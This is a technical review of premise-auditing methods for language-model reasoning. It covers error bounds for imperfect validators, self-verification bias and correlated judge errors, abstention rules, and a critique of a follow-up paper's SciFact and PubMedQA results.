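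Sprague and colleagues raise the same issue about chain of thought itself, arguing that a fair comparison with direct answers should give both methods the same amount of computation. They also separate planning a solution from carrying out the calculations, and find that chain of thought helps mainly with the calculations. The first audit prompt is close to a planning step, but the Mistral results in *Not All Votes Count!* are some evidence that the audit's gains don't come from planning, because making a plan first scored slightly below plain chain of thought.

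The other gap is that the experiments measure only accuracy, although the researchers write in the abstract that the audit improves "both accuracy and faithfulness". By faithfulness they mean that no unsupported premise enters the reasoning. They base the faithfulness claim on theorems, the strongest of which assumes a validator that makes no mistakes. They did not count how many of Mistral's or DeepSeek's solutions used a fact that was not in the question, with or without the audit.

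Counting them would take more than checking final answers, because a correct answer can follow from an unfaithful chain and a wrong answer from a faithful one, as when a model cites the right premises but multiplies incorrectly. A person could read a sample of the solutions and look for invented facts. A program could also change one premise, such as the price of a pen, and check whether the steps that cite it change too. If the model still wrote "$9 for three pens" after the price rose from $3 to $4, that step would not have used the premise it cited.

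### Limitations and follow-up work

Abdaljalil and colleagues' caveat about weak models applies to their own experiments, since they tested only small models. They do not report whether these models' audits were too strict or too lenient. They also list the lack of an outside fact-check as a limitation. For future work, they suggest combining the method with retrieval or formal verification, extending it to scientific and commonsense questions and to longer conversations, and finding a way to reason with premises that have only weak support. The last suggestion would address a weakness of the two labels, which force a borderline case such as the addition rule to either pass or fail.

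There seems to be no published replication of the arithmetic results and no test of the three prompts on a current model. A strong model would probably judge premises better than Mistral-7B does. It would also solve nearly all of these school problems without help, leaving little room for the audit to improve accuracy. Incomplete problems would be a better test for a newer model. The closest follow-up is *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), in which the same group turns to scientific claims and larger models and runs the ablations that the first paper lacks.

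## How a validator's errors become errors in the answer

Abdaljalil and colleagues begin their theory with a perfect validator and then derive an upper limit on how much error a real one can add to the final answers, given its rates of wrong rejection (α) and wrong acceptance (β). Developers could measure the two rates and use such a limit to estimate the damage to the answers, but this limit is loose in ordinary cases and false in some others. The objections and worked examples below are new to this report unless a source is cited.

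### Which premises an answer depends on

The theory first has to define what it means for an answer to use a premise. Suppose Maya buys 4 pens in the pens problem, so she spends $17. If each pen cost $4 instead of $3, she would spend $21. The answer depends on the price of a pen but not on the colour of the notebook.

Abdaljalil and colleagues call a set of premises a support set if holding those premises constant keeps the answer the same, however the other premises change. A support set is minimal if removing any premise from it means it is no longer a support set. The reasoning trace consists of the premises that appear in every minimal support set, which are the ones the answer can't do without. Despite its name, the trace is not the text the model writes. If a model cites the price of a pen but would answer $17 whatever the price, the price is not in its trace.

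An answer counts as a hallucination if its trace contains an unsupported premise. Under a literal reading of this definition, "unsupported" means that the validator rejected the premise, so no answer would count as a hallucination if the validator passed everything. The definition makes sense only if "unsupported" means that the premise actually lacks support.

It can also miss a hallucination when two invented premises supply the same missing information. In the original problem, which says only "some pens", a model might list both "Maya buys 3 pens" and "The pens cost $9 altogether". Either one is enough to reach $14, so neither appears in every minimal support set, and the trace contains neither. The definition therefore doesn't count the $14 as a hallucination, even though it depends on an invented quantity.

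### What a perfect validator guarantees

The strongest theorem is that with a perfect validator, the trace contains only supported premises, so the probability of hallucination is zero. This follows from the definition of the answering system, which depends only on the question and the premises that passed validation. Changing a rejected premise therefore cannot change the answer, and a premise that cannot change the answer is not in the trace.

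This follows from the definition alone, but a real language model doesn't fit that definition. The third prompt includes the whole audited list, with the premises labelled MISSING and the reasons for those labels. The model can still read "Maya buys 3 pens" and has only an instruction not to use it.

Some evidence suggests that text in a prompt affects answers even when it should be ignored. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied five older open models that complete text, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 XL. They measured each model's score for the correct next word, before scores are converted into probabilities. In their running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered it by 2.6. A rejected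 premise about the number of pens is more like the Munich sentence than the computer ones, because it is on topic and proposes a value. But these models had no instruction to ignore the added sentences, so the result shows only that the theory's assumption is not automatically true.

Instructions can work very well. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two models received reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Without instructions on how to use it, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told them to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%, but it also led Llama to withhold an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. So the third prompt may come close to the theoretical guarantee on a reasonably capable model, but only an experiment can show whether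 it does.

Removing the rejected premises from the third prompt would bring the system closer to the definition, but it would also remove the warning that the number of pens is missing, so the model might invent the number again.

Omissions from the list are a larger gap. If the decomposition step leaves out the number of pens, the theory has no variable for it, so an answer of $14 counts as faithful under the theorem.

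### Splitting the risk in two

Abdaljalil and colleagues next divide a system's risk, its expected loss, into two parts. Assumption error is the loss on answers that are hallucinations in the sense above, and inference error is the loss on all other answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Ten answers rest on an unsupported premise, and eight of these are wrong. Of the other 90, nine are wrong because of arithmetic errors. The total risk of 17% is 8 percentage points of assumption error plus 9 of inference error.

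The split is always valid, since every answer falls into one group or the other, but it doesn't identify causes. An answer that invents a number and also multiplies wrongly counts as an assumption error, even though fixing the premise alone would not make it right.

A perfect validator removes all assumption error, but the total risk can still rise. If the model declined to answer the ten questions and the scorer marked every refusal wrong, the model would lose its two lucky guesses and the risk would rise from 17% to 19%. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that their guarantees concern which premises enter the trace, and that correctness also depends on how the system handles the missing ones.

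### The bound on excess risk

Real validators make mistakes, so the main result concerns excess risk: the risk of the audit with a real validator minus its risk with a perfect one. Each answer's loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound is:

excess risk ≤ Σ βᵢuᵢvᵢ + Σ αᵢnᵢΔᵢ

Both sums run over all the listed premises, and the symbols, slightly simplified from the paper, have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning for premise i |
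|---|---|
| βᵢ | Chance that the validator passes it, if it is unsupported |
| uᵢ | Chance that it is unsupported |
| vᵢ | Chance that the answer uses it, once it has wrongly passed |
| αᵢ | Chance that the validator rejects it, if it is supported |
| nᵢ | Chance that the answer under a perfect audit needs it |
| Δᵢ | The most that withholding it can add to the loss |

The left-hand sum, the acceptance term, is the expected number of unsupported premises that get into the answer. Each adds at most 1 to the loss, because no loss exceeds 1. The other sum, the rejection term, is the total expected harm from needed premises that the validator rejected.

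In the version of the pens problem where Maya buys 4 pens, the answer needs four premises: the two prices, the number of pens and the addition rule. Suppose the model also lists an invented premise, that the shop gives a 10% discount. If the validator accepts an invented premise with probability β = 0.2, and the model uses the discount 80% of the time once it is accepted, the acceptance term is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the validator rejects each needed premise with probability α = 0.05, and losing any of them makes the answer wrong, the rejection term is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The validator's mistakes therefore add at most 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36, or 36 percentage points, to the error rate.

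If the errors were independent, the model would avoid all of them with probability 0.84 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.68, so the excess risk would be about 0.32, a little below the bound. The bound is higher because it counts a question twice when two errors occur in it. This overcounting grows with the length of the problem. With twenty needed premises, the rejection term alone reaches 20 × 0.05 = 1, which makes the bound useless because excess risk can never exceed 1. With independent errors, the chance of losing at least one of the twenty premises would be about 64%.

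Abdaljalil and colleagues also give a tighter version, which counts the loss from wrong acceptances at most once per question. This helps when a list contains many invented premises, but it changes nothing in the example, which has only one. It does not cap the rejection term.

The error rates in the example are fairly optimistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong solutions to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With those rates, the bound in the example would be about 0.92. Another verifier in the review, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which would make the bound about 1.6. Checking whether a price appears in a two-sentence question is much easier than checking a solution, so the error rates for premises should usually be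 lower, but they must be very low for the bound to be informative for problems of any length.

The rates can also change with what is already in the validator's context. Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave models the same correct mathematical reasoning to check, with or without an earlier episode of auditing and repair in the context. The earlier episode lowered false alarms, which correspond to wrong rejections, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The models had mostly become more lenient rather than better at telling right from wrong, so wrong acceptances probably rose. Values of α and β measured on single questions may therefore be wrong for a long conversation with many audits.

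### Cases in which the bound fails

Abdaljalil and colleagues concede that the bound may be loose but write that "it is always safe". That claim has at least two exceptions, both in the rejection term.

One exception arises when rejections are concentrated on the questions whose answers need the rejected premise. The rejection term multiplies the chance that an answer needs a premise by the average chance of rejecting it, which is valid only if need and rejection are independent. Suppose that a supported premise is on the list for every question, but only half of the answers need it. The validator rejects it in 10% of questions, and the answers to all of those questions need it. The true loss is then 0.10, but the rejection term is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

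This worry is realistic because a strict validator is probably most likely to reject the inferred premises that matter most in solving a hard problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest using average rates when a validator's rates vary between questions, but the example shows that an average isn't enough. The term should use the rejection rate among questions whose answers use the premise.

The other exception involves duplicated information. Suppose the question states that Maya buys 4 pens and later that she puts all 4 of her pens in a bag, and the model lists both statements. Let α be 0.2 for each, and assume that the validator's errors are independent and that it makes no mistakes about the other premises. Losing only one statement does no harm because the model can get the number from the other. Losing both leaves the model without the number, so the true excess risk is the probability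 of losing both, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But if Δ means the loss from withholding one premise while keeping all the others, Δ is zero for both statements, and so the rejection term is zero too.

The paper defines Δ as the "maximal marginal loss increase" from withholding a premise. The problem goes away if Δ is read as the largest loss that withholding the premise can add, whatever other premises the validator has already rejected. Once the validator has rejected the bag statement, withholding "Maya buys 4 pens" loses the whole answer, so Δ is 1. Δ for the bag statement is also 1, for the same reason. The rejection term becomes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is safe but ten times too high.

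This reading isn't enough, because the rejection term also includes the chance that the answer needs each premise. Under the paper's definition, an answer needs only the premises in its trace. Neither statement about the pens is in every minimal support set, so the term would be zero again. The repair also has to count a premise as needed if it appears in at least one minimal support set. With both changes, and with the rejection rate measured on the questions where the premise matters, the rejection term is safe in these examples.

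### Comparing with no audit

Even a correct version of the bound would not show that auditing helps, because it compares a real audit with a perfect one. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong without an audit and would get 15% wrong with a perfect audit. If the excess risk is at most 0.36, the error rate with the real audit could be as high as 51%. The real audit helps only if its mistakes add less than 5 percentage points, and the theory can't be used to tell whether they do.

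The bound also does not account for errors from premises that the decomposition step missed. A perfect validator and a real one receive the same incomplete list, so the error from an omission is part of both risks and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

A more basic difficulty is explaining where the benefit of an audit comes from. An ideal reasoner who has read the question is already certain of any supported premise, so confirming it adds no information, and a perfect audit would leave the reasoner's answers unchanged. Real models overlook facts and invent others, so writing out the premises may well help them. But this is a claim about how language models behave, and Abdaljalil and colleagues' equations don't include any such weakness for the audit to correct.

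*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a system whose reliance on its verifier can be adjusted. The system multiplies the probability of each candidate answer by the verifier's score raised to some power. At a power of zero the verifier has no effect, and higher powers give it more influence over which answer wins. When the errors in the scores are small, the upper bound on the distortion they cause grows in proportion to the power. The paper therefore recommends setting the power according to how much the verifier can be trusted, instead of always setting it high. Audit-of-Understanding has no such setting, because a premise either passes or fails.

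### The cost of averaging over missing premises

The theory's averaging over missing premises can take a lot of computation. Validation needs one check per premise, but if k yes-or-no premises are missing, the system may have to consider 2ᵏ combinations, or 1,024 for ten premises and about a million for twenty. For quantities, the numbers of possible values multiply, so if the number of pens, the price of a pen and the price of the notebook are all missing, and each has ten plausible values, there are 1,000 combinations.

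Abdaljalil and colleagues note that the computation is manageable if each premise interacts with only a few others, and state that it falls to the sum of the numbers of values, which would be 30 here, if the missing premises are independent. Independence isn't enough for that, because the answer's dependence on the premises must also break into separate parts. For example, the cost of the pens is their number multiplied by their price, so the system generally has to consider the two values together even if neither gives any information about the other.

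Abdaljalil and colleagues say that the probabilities used in the averaging need not represent real evidence. They suggest choosing them conservatively or abstaining when the answer depends too much on the missing premises.

### When to abstain

In the theory, abstaining incurs a fixed loss λ between 0 and 1. The system abstains if the expected loss of its best answer is at least λ. When answers are simply right or wrong, it abstains if the most likely answer has a probability of 1 − λ or less.

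Suppose Maya is equally likely to have bought one, two, three, four or five pens. Any total the model chooses has a 20% chance of being right and an expected loss of 0.8. The system abstains if λ = 0.3 but picks a number and answers if λ = 0.9, because refusing then counts as a greater loss than a probable error. So even with a perfect validator, the decision rule can produce the silent guess that the audit is meant to stop. The third prompt doesn't use this rule, and the theory has no separate score for a conditional reply such as 3n + 5.

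The rule comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, who published it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, such as numerals in magnetic ink on cheques. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints that paper and Chow's 1970 sequel. Damaged print could make a character ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject it. Each outcome had a penalty, which was higher for a rejection than for a correct reading, and higher still for a misreading. The penalty could also vary between misreadings, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. Chow proved that the best system picks the decision with the lowest expected penalty.

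When all errors have the same cost, this gives a simple threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, in which the system should choose a class only if its probability exceeds 0.8. The rejection cost can also vary with the input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). That would suit a chatbot, because declining to estimate a shopping bill has quite different consequences from declining to suggest a drug dose.

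In the 1970 paper, Chow showed that a stricter threshold reduces errors but increases rejections, and that each further reduction in errors requires more rejections than the last. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking which answers were wrong. Researchers who study selective answering now plot similar tradeoffs between errors and rejections.

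All this assumes that the system's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Language models' probabilities contain errors too, and the models don't necessarily apply a sensible threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Under Chow's rule, that would imply a λ of about 0.61. When the researchers gave the model an explicit threshold, it put too little weight on its own confidence and was moderately overcautious.

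An audit could state its λ in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a similar step for tests of language models, whose instructions would state a confidence target and a matching penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence when an error loses one point, and above 90% when it loses nine. These targets correspond to λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

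### When the same model lists, checks and solves

Because one model does all three steps in Audit-of-Understanding, its errors can reinforce each other. If it invented a discount because shops in school problems often give one, it may accept the discount for the same reason and then use it. It may also accept an unsupported premise more readily because the premise would be useful. The bound accounts for this only if researchers measure β and the rate of use on the model's own invented premises. A β measured on other models' or people's errors will probably be too low.

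*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more readily models accept their own errors than other models' errors. Six open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Depending on the model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had produced it, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

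In the discount example, these ratios would raise β from 0.2 to between 0.37 and 0.68, and the bound from 0.36 to between about 0.49 and 0.74. This is only an illustration, because medical images are much harder to check than short texts.

Text-only models show a similar pattern. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including GSM8K. They measured how much accuracy a solver could gain by trying again until a verifier accepted its answer. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a verifier in a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Self-checking may add little partly because newer reasoning models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let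 me check" in 96% of their outputs.

Using a different model as the validator helps less than one might expect, because different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A stronger validator may therefore make fewer errors, but those it does make may be more like the solver's.

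*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a task closer to premise validation. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 on the main dataset. By a standard formula, nine votes with that correlation carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, as often as the best single model. If the errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so these error rates are higher than they would be for clearly stated premises.

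*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data and reports that, because their errors were correlated, they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new model family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same family.

These correlations reduce the benefit of adding a second validator. Suppose a premise must pass two validators, each with β = 0.2. If their errors were independent, an unsupported premise would get through 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, it gets through about 10% of the time. Requiring both to agree also raises α from 0.05 to about 0.08, because either validator can reject a good premise. In the discount example, the bound rises from 0.36 to 0.40, because the problem has four needed premises that could be wrongly rejected and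 only one invented premise to catch. A second validator would help more in a problem with several invented premises.

Correlated errors can also make an audit less harmful. If the validator is strict on some questions and lenient on others, so that it rejects either all four needed premises in a question or none, it spoils only 5% of answers, compared with about 19% if the rejections are independent. But when the question states the number of pens twice, the same correlation stops the second statement from serving as a backup. With α = 0.2, the validator would reject both statements 20% of the time instead of 4%.

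Checking by the same model can still work. *VeriHarness* (2026) notes that a verifier can concentrate on one claim, look up evidence the solver never consulted, compare attempts that disagree, and follow a checklist based on earlier failures. The second audit prompt helps the model concentrate, since it only has to label premises, but provides no new evidence or competing attempts.

The results also differ between models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check steps in difficult mathematical solutions. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But some errors are hard to see whichever model made them. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, and all three models found errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

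The form of the check also seems to matter. When Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the same error or made a compatible one 79% of the time. They then reduced each answer to one small visual distinction, had the model observe it without seeing either candidate answer, and used that observation to decide. This lowered wrong acceptances by 14.6 points compared with the best method that hid the answer. A premise audit could do something similar by asking "How many pens does the question say Maya buys?" before showing the validator "Maya buys 3 pens". The validator would then have to look for a number in the text, and the original pens problem contains none.

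## Auditing scientific claims with a separate entailment model

*Knowing When Not to Answer*, the February 2026 follow-up to Audit-of-Understanding, uses a separate entailment model to compare premises with scientific evidence. A language model still lists the premises, which the paper calls conditions. Fixed rules turn the entailment model's results into a verdict, and the system abstains if its confidence is too low.

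### From a question to a verdict

Suppose someone asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 60, and the evidence is the abstract of a clinical trial. The language model might split the question into two conditions:

- The participants were over 60.
- Blood pressure fell more with the drug than with a placebo.

The model marks a condition as critical if the conclusion fails without it, and at least one condition must be critical. Most inputs produce two to four conditions, of which 60–70% are critical. The others are there for human readers and don't affect the verdict.

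The validator is a small entailment model based on DeBERTa, a text classifier, and was trained on general sentence pairs, not scientific ones. It compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence and gives probabilities for support, contradiction and neutrality. The system keeps the highest support score and the highest contradiction score for each condition, even if they come from different sentences. If the contradiction score reaches a threshold, the system labels the condition contradicted. Otherwise, it labels the condition supported if the support score reaches a second threshold, and missing if it doesn't. The researchers set both thresholds by hand to avoid false support and used the same values throughout, but don't report those values.

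Audit-of-Understanding has no equivalent of the "contradicted" label. The rules for combining the labels depend on the dataset. SciFact contains scientific claims to check against evidence, and PubMedQA contains biomedical questions to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" from an abstract.

| Labels of the critical conditions | SciFact verdict | PubMedQA verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least one contradicted | Refutes | No |
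| All supported | Supports | Yes |
| Some supported, the rest missing | Not enough information | Yes |
| All missing | Not enough information | Maybe |

The third row is hard to defend for PubMedQA. The researchers argue that partial evidence in an abstract can justify a "yes". But they define a critical condition as one whose failure alone invalidates the conclusion, so answering "yes" is odd when a critical condition has no evidence.

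Checking one sentence at a time also causes errors, as it did in Kim and colleagues' presupposition checker. If one sentence gives the fall in blood pressure with the drug and another gives the fall with the placebo, neither sentence alone supports the second condition. The validator would then label that condition missing, which is a wrong rejection.

Taking the highest score also makes a false alarm more likely with each additional sentence. Suppose the entailment model wrongly finds a contradiction in 2% of sentence pairs, and its errors are independent. With ten sentences, it wrongly labels a condition as contradicted about 18% of the time. With three critical conditions, at least one gets that label about 45% of the time, and a single contradicted condition is enough to produce a "no".

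### Confidence from the strongest condition

The system computes a margin for each condition and takes the largest one, ignoring its sign, as its confidence:

mᵢ = (highest support score for condition i) − (highest contradiction score for condition i)

confidence = the largest |mᵢ| among the critical conditions

It gives its verdict if the confidence is at least τ, a threshold between 0 and 1, and abstains otherwise.

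In the blood pressure example, suppose both conditions are critical. The abstract states the participants' ages, so the first condition has a support score of 0.96, a contradiction score of 0.01 and a margin of 0.95. It doesn't report their blood pressure, so the second condition has scores of 0.03 and 0.01 and a margin of 0.02. Under the PubMedQA rule, one supported condition is enough, so the system answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.95, concluding that the drug works from the fact that the participants were over 60.

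The researchers also describe a weakest-link rule, which uses the smallest margin instead of the largest. The confidence is then 0.02, and the system abstains at any reasonable threshold. But this rule also makes the system abstain when it should answer "no". If the evidence clearly contradicted one critical condition and did not mention the other, the margins might be −0.95 and 0.02. The system would abstain, even though one contradiction is enough to justify a "no". A better rule might use the weakest support when the verdict is "yes" and the strongest contradiction when it is "no". The researchers also mention averaging the margins, but they report results only for the largest margin.

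The researchers also point out that a margin near zero can mean two different things. Scores of 0.03 and 0.01 mean that the evidence doesn't address the condition, while scores of 0.90 and 0.88 mean that it seems to both support and contradict the condition. In the second case, the blood pressure condition would probably count as contradicted, because contradiction takes priority. The system would answer "no" with a confidence of 0.95, but that confidence would come from the *support* for the participants' ages.

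### Risk and coverage for six models

Raising τ makes the system answer fewer questions. To measure whether the remaining answers are better, the researchers use two quantities:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

If the system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 20 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 25%. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every value of τ. If confidence is informative, risk falls as coverage falls, because the system first withholds the answers most likely to be wrong.

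The researchers tested six language models, from Flan-T5 Large (2022) to GPT-5.2 (2025), and used the same entailment model for all the checking. This table shows the error rates when the system answered 100%, 90% and 80% of the questions.

| Model | PubMedQA: 100% | 90% | 80% | SciFact: 100% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 49.6% |
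| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 60.0% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 59.5% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 60.5% | 55.9% | 50.6% |

Abstention increased the error rate on PubMedQA, although the researchers conclude that it matters more than the choice of model and write that it often halves the error rate. In the table, all six models had higher error rates at 90% and 80% coverage than when the system answered everything. With Flan-T5, for example, about 35% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 46% of the answers the system gave. The researchers prove that a stricter threshold can't raise the risk if less confident answers are at least as likely to be wrong as more confident ones, but these results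 suggest that this condition doesn't hold on PubMedQA.

The increases are small, and the samples seem to be small too, since every reported accuracy is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 questions per dataset. By the researchers' own statistical bound, an error rate measured on 160 answers could be off by about 11 percentage points. So abstention may not do harm at these levels, but there is no sign that it helps. The choice of model mattered more, with a 21-point gap between Flan-T5 and GPT-5.2.

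Even that gap is weak evidence of which model answers biomedical questions best, because the models only write the conditions, while the entailment model and the rules do the rest. The researchers suggest that Flan-T5 did well because it wrote fewer speculative conditions. This is plausible, since each extra critical condition is another chance for a false contradiction.

The PubMedQA accuracies are also low in absolute terms. About 55% of the answers in the full expert-labelled dataset are "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about 55%. Only Flan-T5 did better, at 56%. The sample may have a different mix of answers, but one of the ablations shows that 17.5% of the sample's answers were "maybe", so either "yes" or "no" must account for at least 41%. Llama, Mistral and GPT-5.2 scored 40% or less, which is worse than always giving the most common answer.

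*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) counts the correct answers a system withholds, which a risk–coverage curve doesn't show. It calls these "lost value" and finds them by comparing each abstention with the answer that ordinary chain of thought gave. One of its methods abstained on 12.3% of questions, and the share of all questions answered wrongly fell by 4.2 percentage points. If the method changed no other answers, about two-thirds of its abstentions replaced a correct answer. This could still be worthwhile in medicine, where a wrong answer can do much more harm than a referral to an expert.

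*Knowing When Not to Answer* makes no such trade-off because it assumes there is no penalty for abstaining. Under that assumption, the best policy is never to answer. Chow's rule avoids this by penalizing each abstention.

### Every SciFact claim had the same label

On SciFact, the error rate falls as coverage falls, but ablations with GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large show a more basic problem with these results.

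| Setting | PubMedQA accuracy, GPT-5.2 | PubMedQA accuracy, Mistral | SciFact accuracy, GPT-5.2 | SciFact accuracy, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 35.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 40.5% |
| No decomposition | 55.0% | 55.0% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| No audit | 17.5% | 17.5% | 100% | 100% |
| No abstention | 34.0% | 39.5% | 0% | 0% |

With the audit off, the system looks at no evidence and always gives its default verdict, "not enough information" on SciFact and "maybe" on PubMedQA. It scored 100% on SciFact, so "not enough information" must have been the recorded answer to every claim. When the researchers turned abstention off, forcing a definite answer, the score fell to 0%, as expected if "supports" and "refutes" were always wrong.

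The macro-F1 scores, which average the separate scores for the three labels, confirm this. A label that never occurs in the data scores 0, while perfect answers score 1 on every label that does occur. With the audit off, macro-F1 was 0.333, which together with perfect accuracy means that only one label occurred. If all the recorded answers are the same and the system gets a fraction a of them right, then

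macro-F1 = 2a / (3(1 + a))

For a = 0.395, this gives 0.189, exactly the reported figure. All six models' SciFact scores fit the formula to within rounding.

The researchers acknowledge that some of the ablation results are degenerate. They explain that without the audit, the system falls back on a default that "mirrors the majority or null label", and that the perfect score is not evidence of good reasoning. This is correct, but always predicting the majority label gives 100% accuracy only if every example has that label, and they don't mention that this also affects the main results.

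SciFact is supposed to contain supported and refuted claims as well, so a loading error seems likely. Suppose about 40% of the sampled claims came with no evidence sentences. The system would answer "not enough information" for those and give definite verdicts for most of the rest. If the loading error then labeled every claim "not enough information", the measured accuracy would be about 40%, as reported. This is a guess, but checking the researchers' shared code could confirm or rule it out. If it is right, many of the verdicts counted as errors may have been correct. If the labels are instead genuine, the system gave a definite verdict on about 60% of claims that lacked sufficient evidence, a very high rate of wrong acceptance.

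The fall in SciFact's error rate is also suspicious because the confidence formula should first withhold answers that were counted as correct. A claim whose conditions match nothing in the evidence has margins near zero and gets the verdict "not enough information", which always counted as correct. But for the error rate to drop from about 60% to 50% at 80% coverage, nearly all of the withheld answers must have been definite verdicts that were wrong. The code may therefore calculate confidence differently from the published formula.

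The curves also seem to start from an artificial point of zero error at zero coverage. The researchers summarise each curve by its area, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. With the audit off on PubMedQA, every question should get the same minimal confidence, so abstention can't separate good answers from bad ones and the error rate should stay at 82.5%. But the reported error at 80% coverage is 66.0%, exactly 0.8 × 82.5%, and the reported area is 0.413, half of 0.825. Both numbers fit a straight line from the artificial point to 82.5% at full coverage. The same thing probably happened on SciFact with abstention off, where every answer was wrong but the areas were 0.843 and 0.833 instead of 1. The published areas therefore probably make abstention look more useful than it was.

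### Splitting the question made the answers worse

The most informative ablation removed decomposition and had the entailment model check the whole question as a single condition. PubMedQA accuracy rose from 35.0% to 55.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55.0% for Mistral. The final scores are identical because neither GPT-5.2 nor Mistral has a role in this setting.

The researchers attribute the lower risk in this setting to caution, since a single broad condition leads to more uncertainty and earlier abstention. But the accuracy figures cover all the questions, so earlier abstention can't explain a gain of 17.5 or 20 points. More likely, splitting gave the entailment model more chances to find a false contradiction. The researchers also argue that decomposition shows a reader which part of a claim lacks support. This is an advantage if the labels are reliable, but the researchers didn't check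 the conditions or the labels by hand, so α and β remain unknown.

*PAVE* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had more success with a different kind of decomposition. It extracts short facts relevant to the question from retrieved text, drafts an answer, scores how well the facts support it, and revises the draft if the score is too low. GPT-4o mini did every step. On 1,000 PubMedQA questions, accuracy rose from 71.2% with direct answers to 73.3%. The same model scored 48.5% in the condition audit, although on a different sample. On SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 95.1%. Scoring drafts without extracting facts gave only 63.6%. Much of the SQuAD gain may come from shorter answers, because in a sample of 100 questions the median answer was 71 words with scoring alone and 2 words with the full method. The method also lists only facts found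 in the source, so it never lists a premise that the answer needs but the source lacks.

### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

The condition audit paper notes that its method doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, and suggests adding conformal calibration. This statistical technique uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on similar new inputs below a target on average. The target is usually written α, but here it is ε because α already stands for the rate of wrong rejections.

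Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the technique to GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 splits an answer into small claims and scores each one, and a filter removes the claims that score below a threshold. In one example, the filter removes the false claim that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and keeps the claim that he was the 16th president. The most promising scoring method generated five more answers to the same question and counted how many supported each claim.

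Calibration has three steps:

1. People check every claim in n answers.
2. For each answer, a program finds its safe threshold, the lowest one at which no false claim remains, there or at any higher threshold.
3. The program sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

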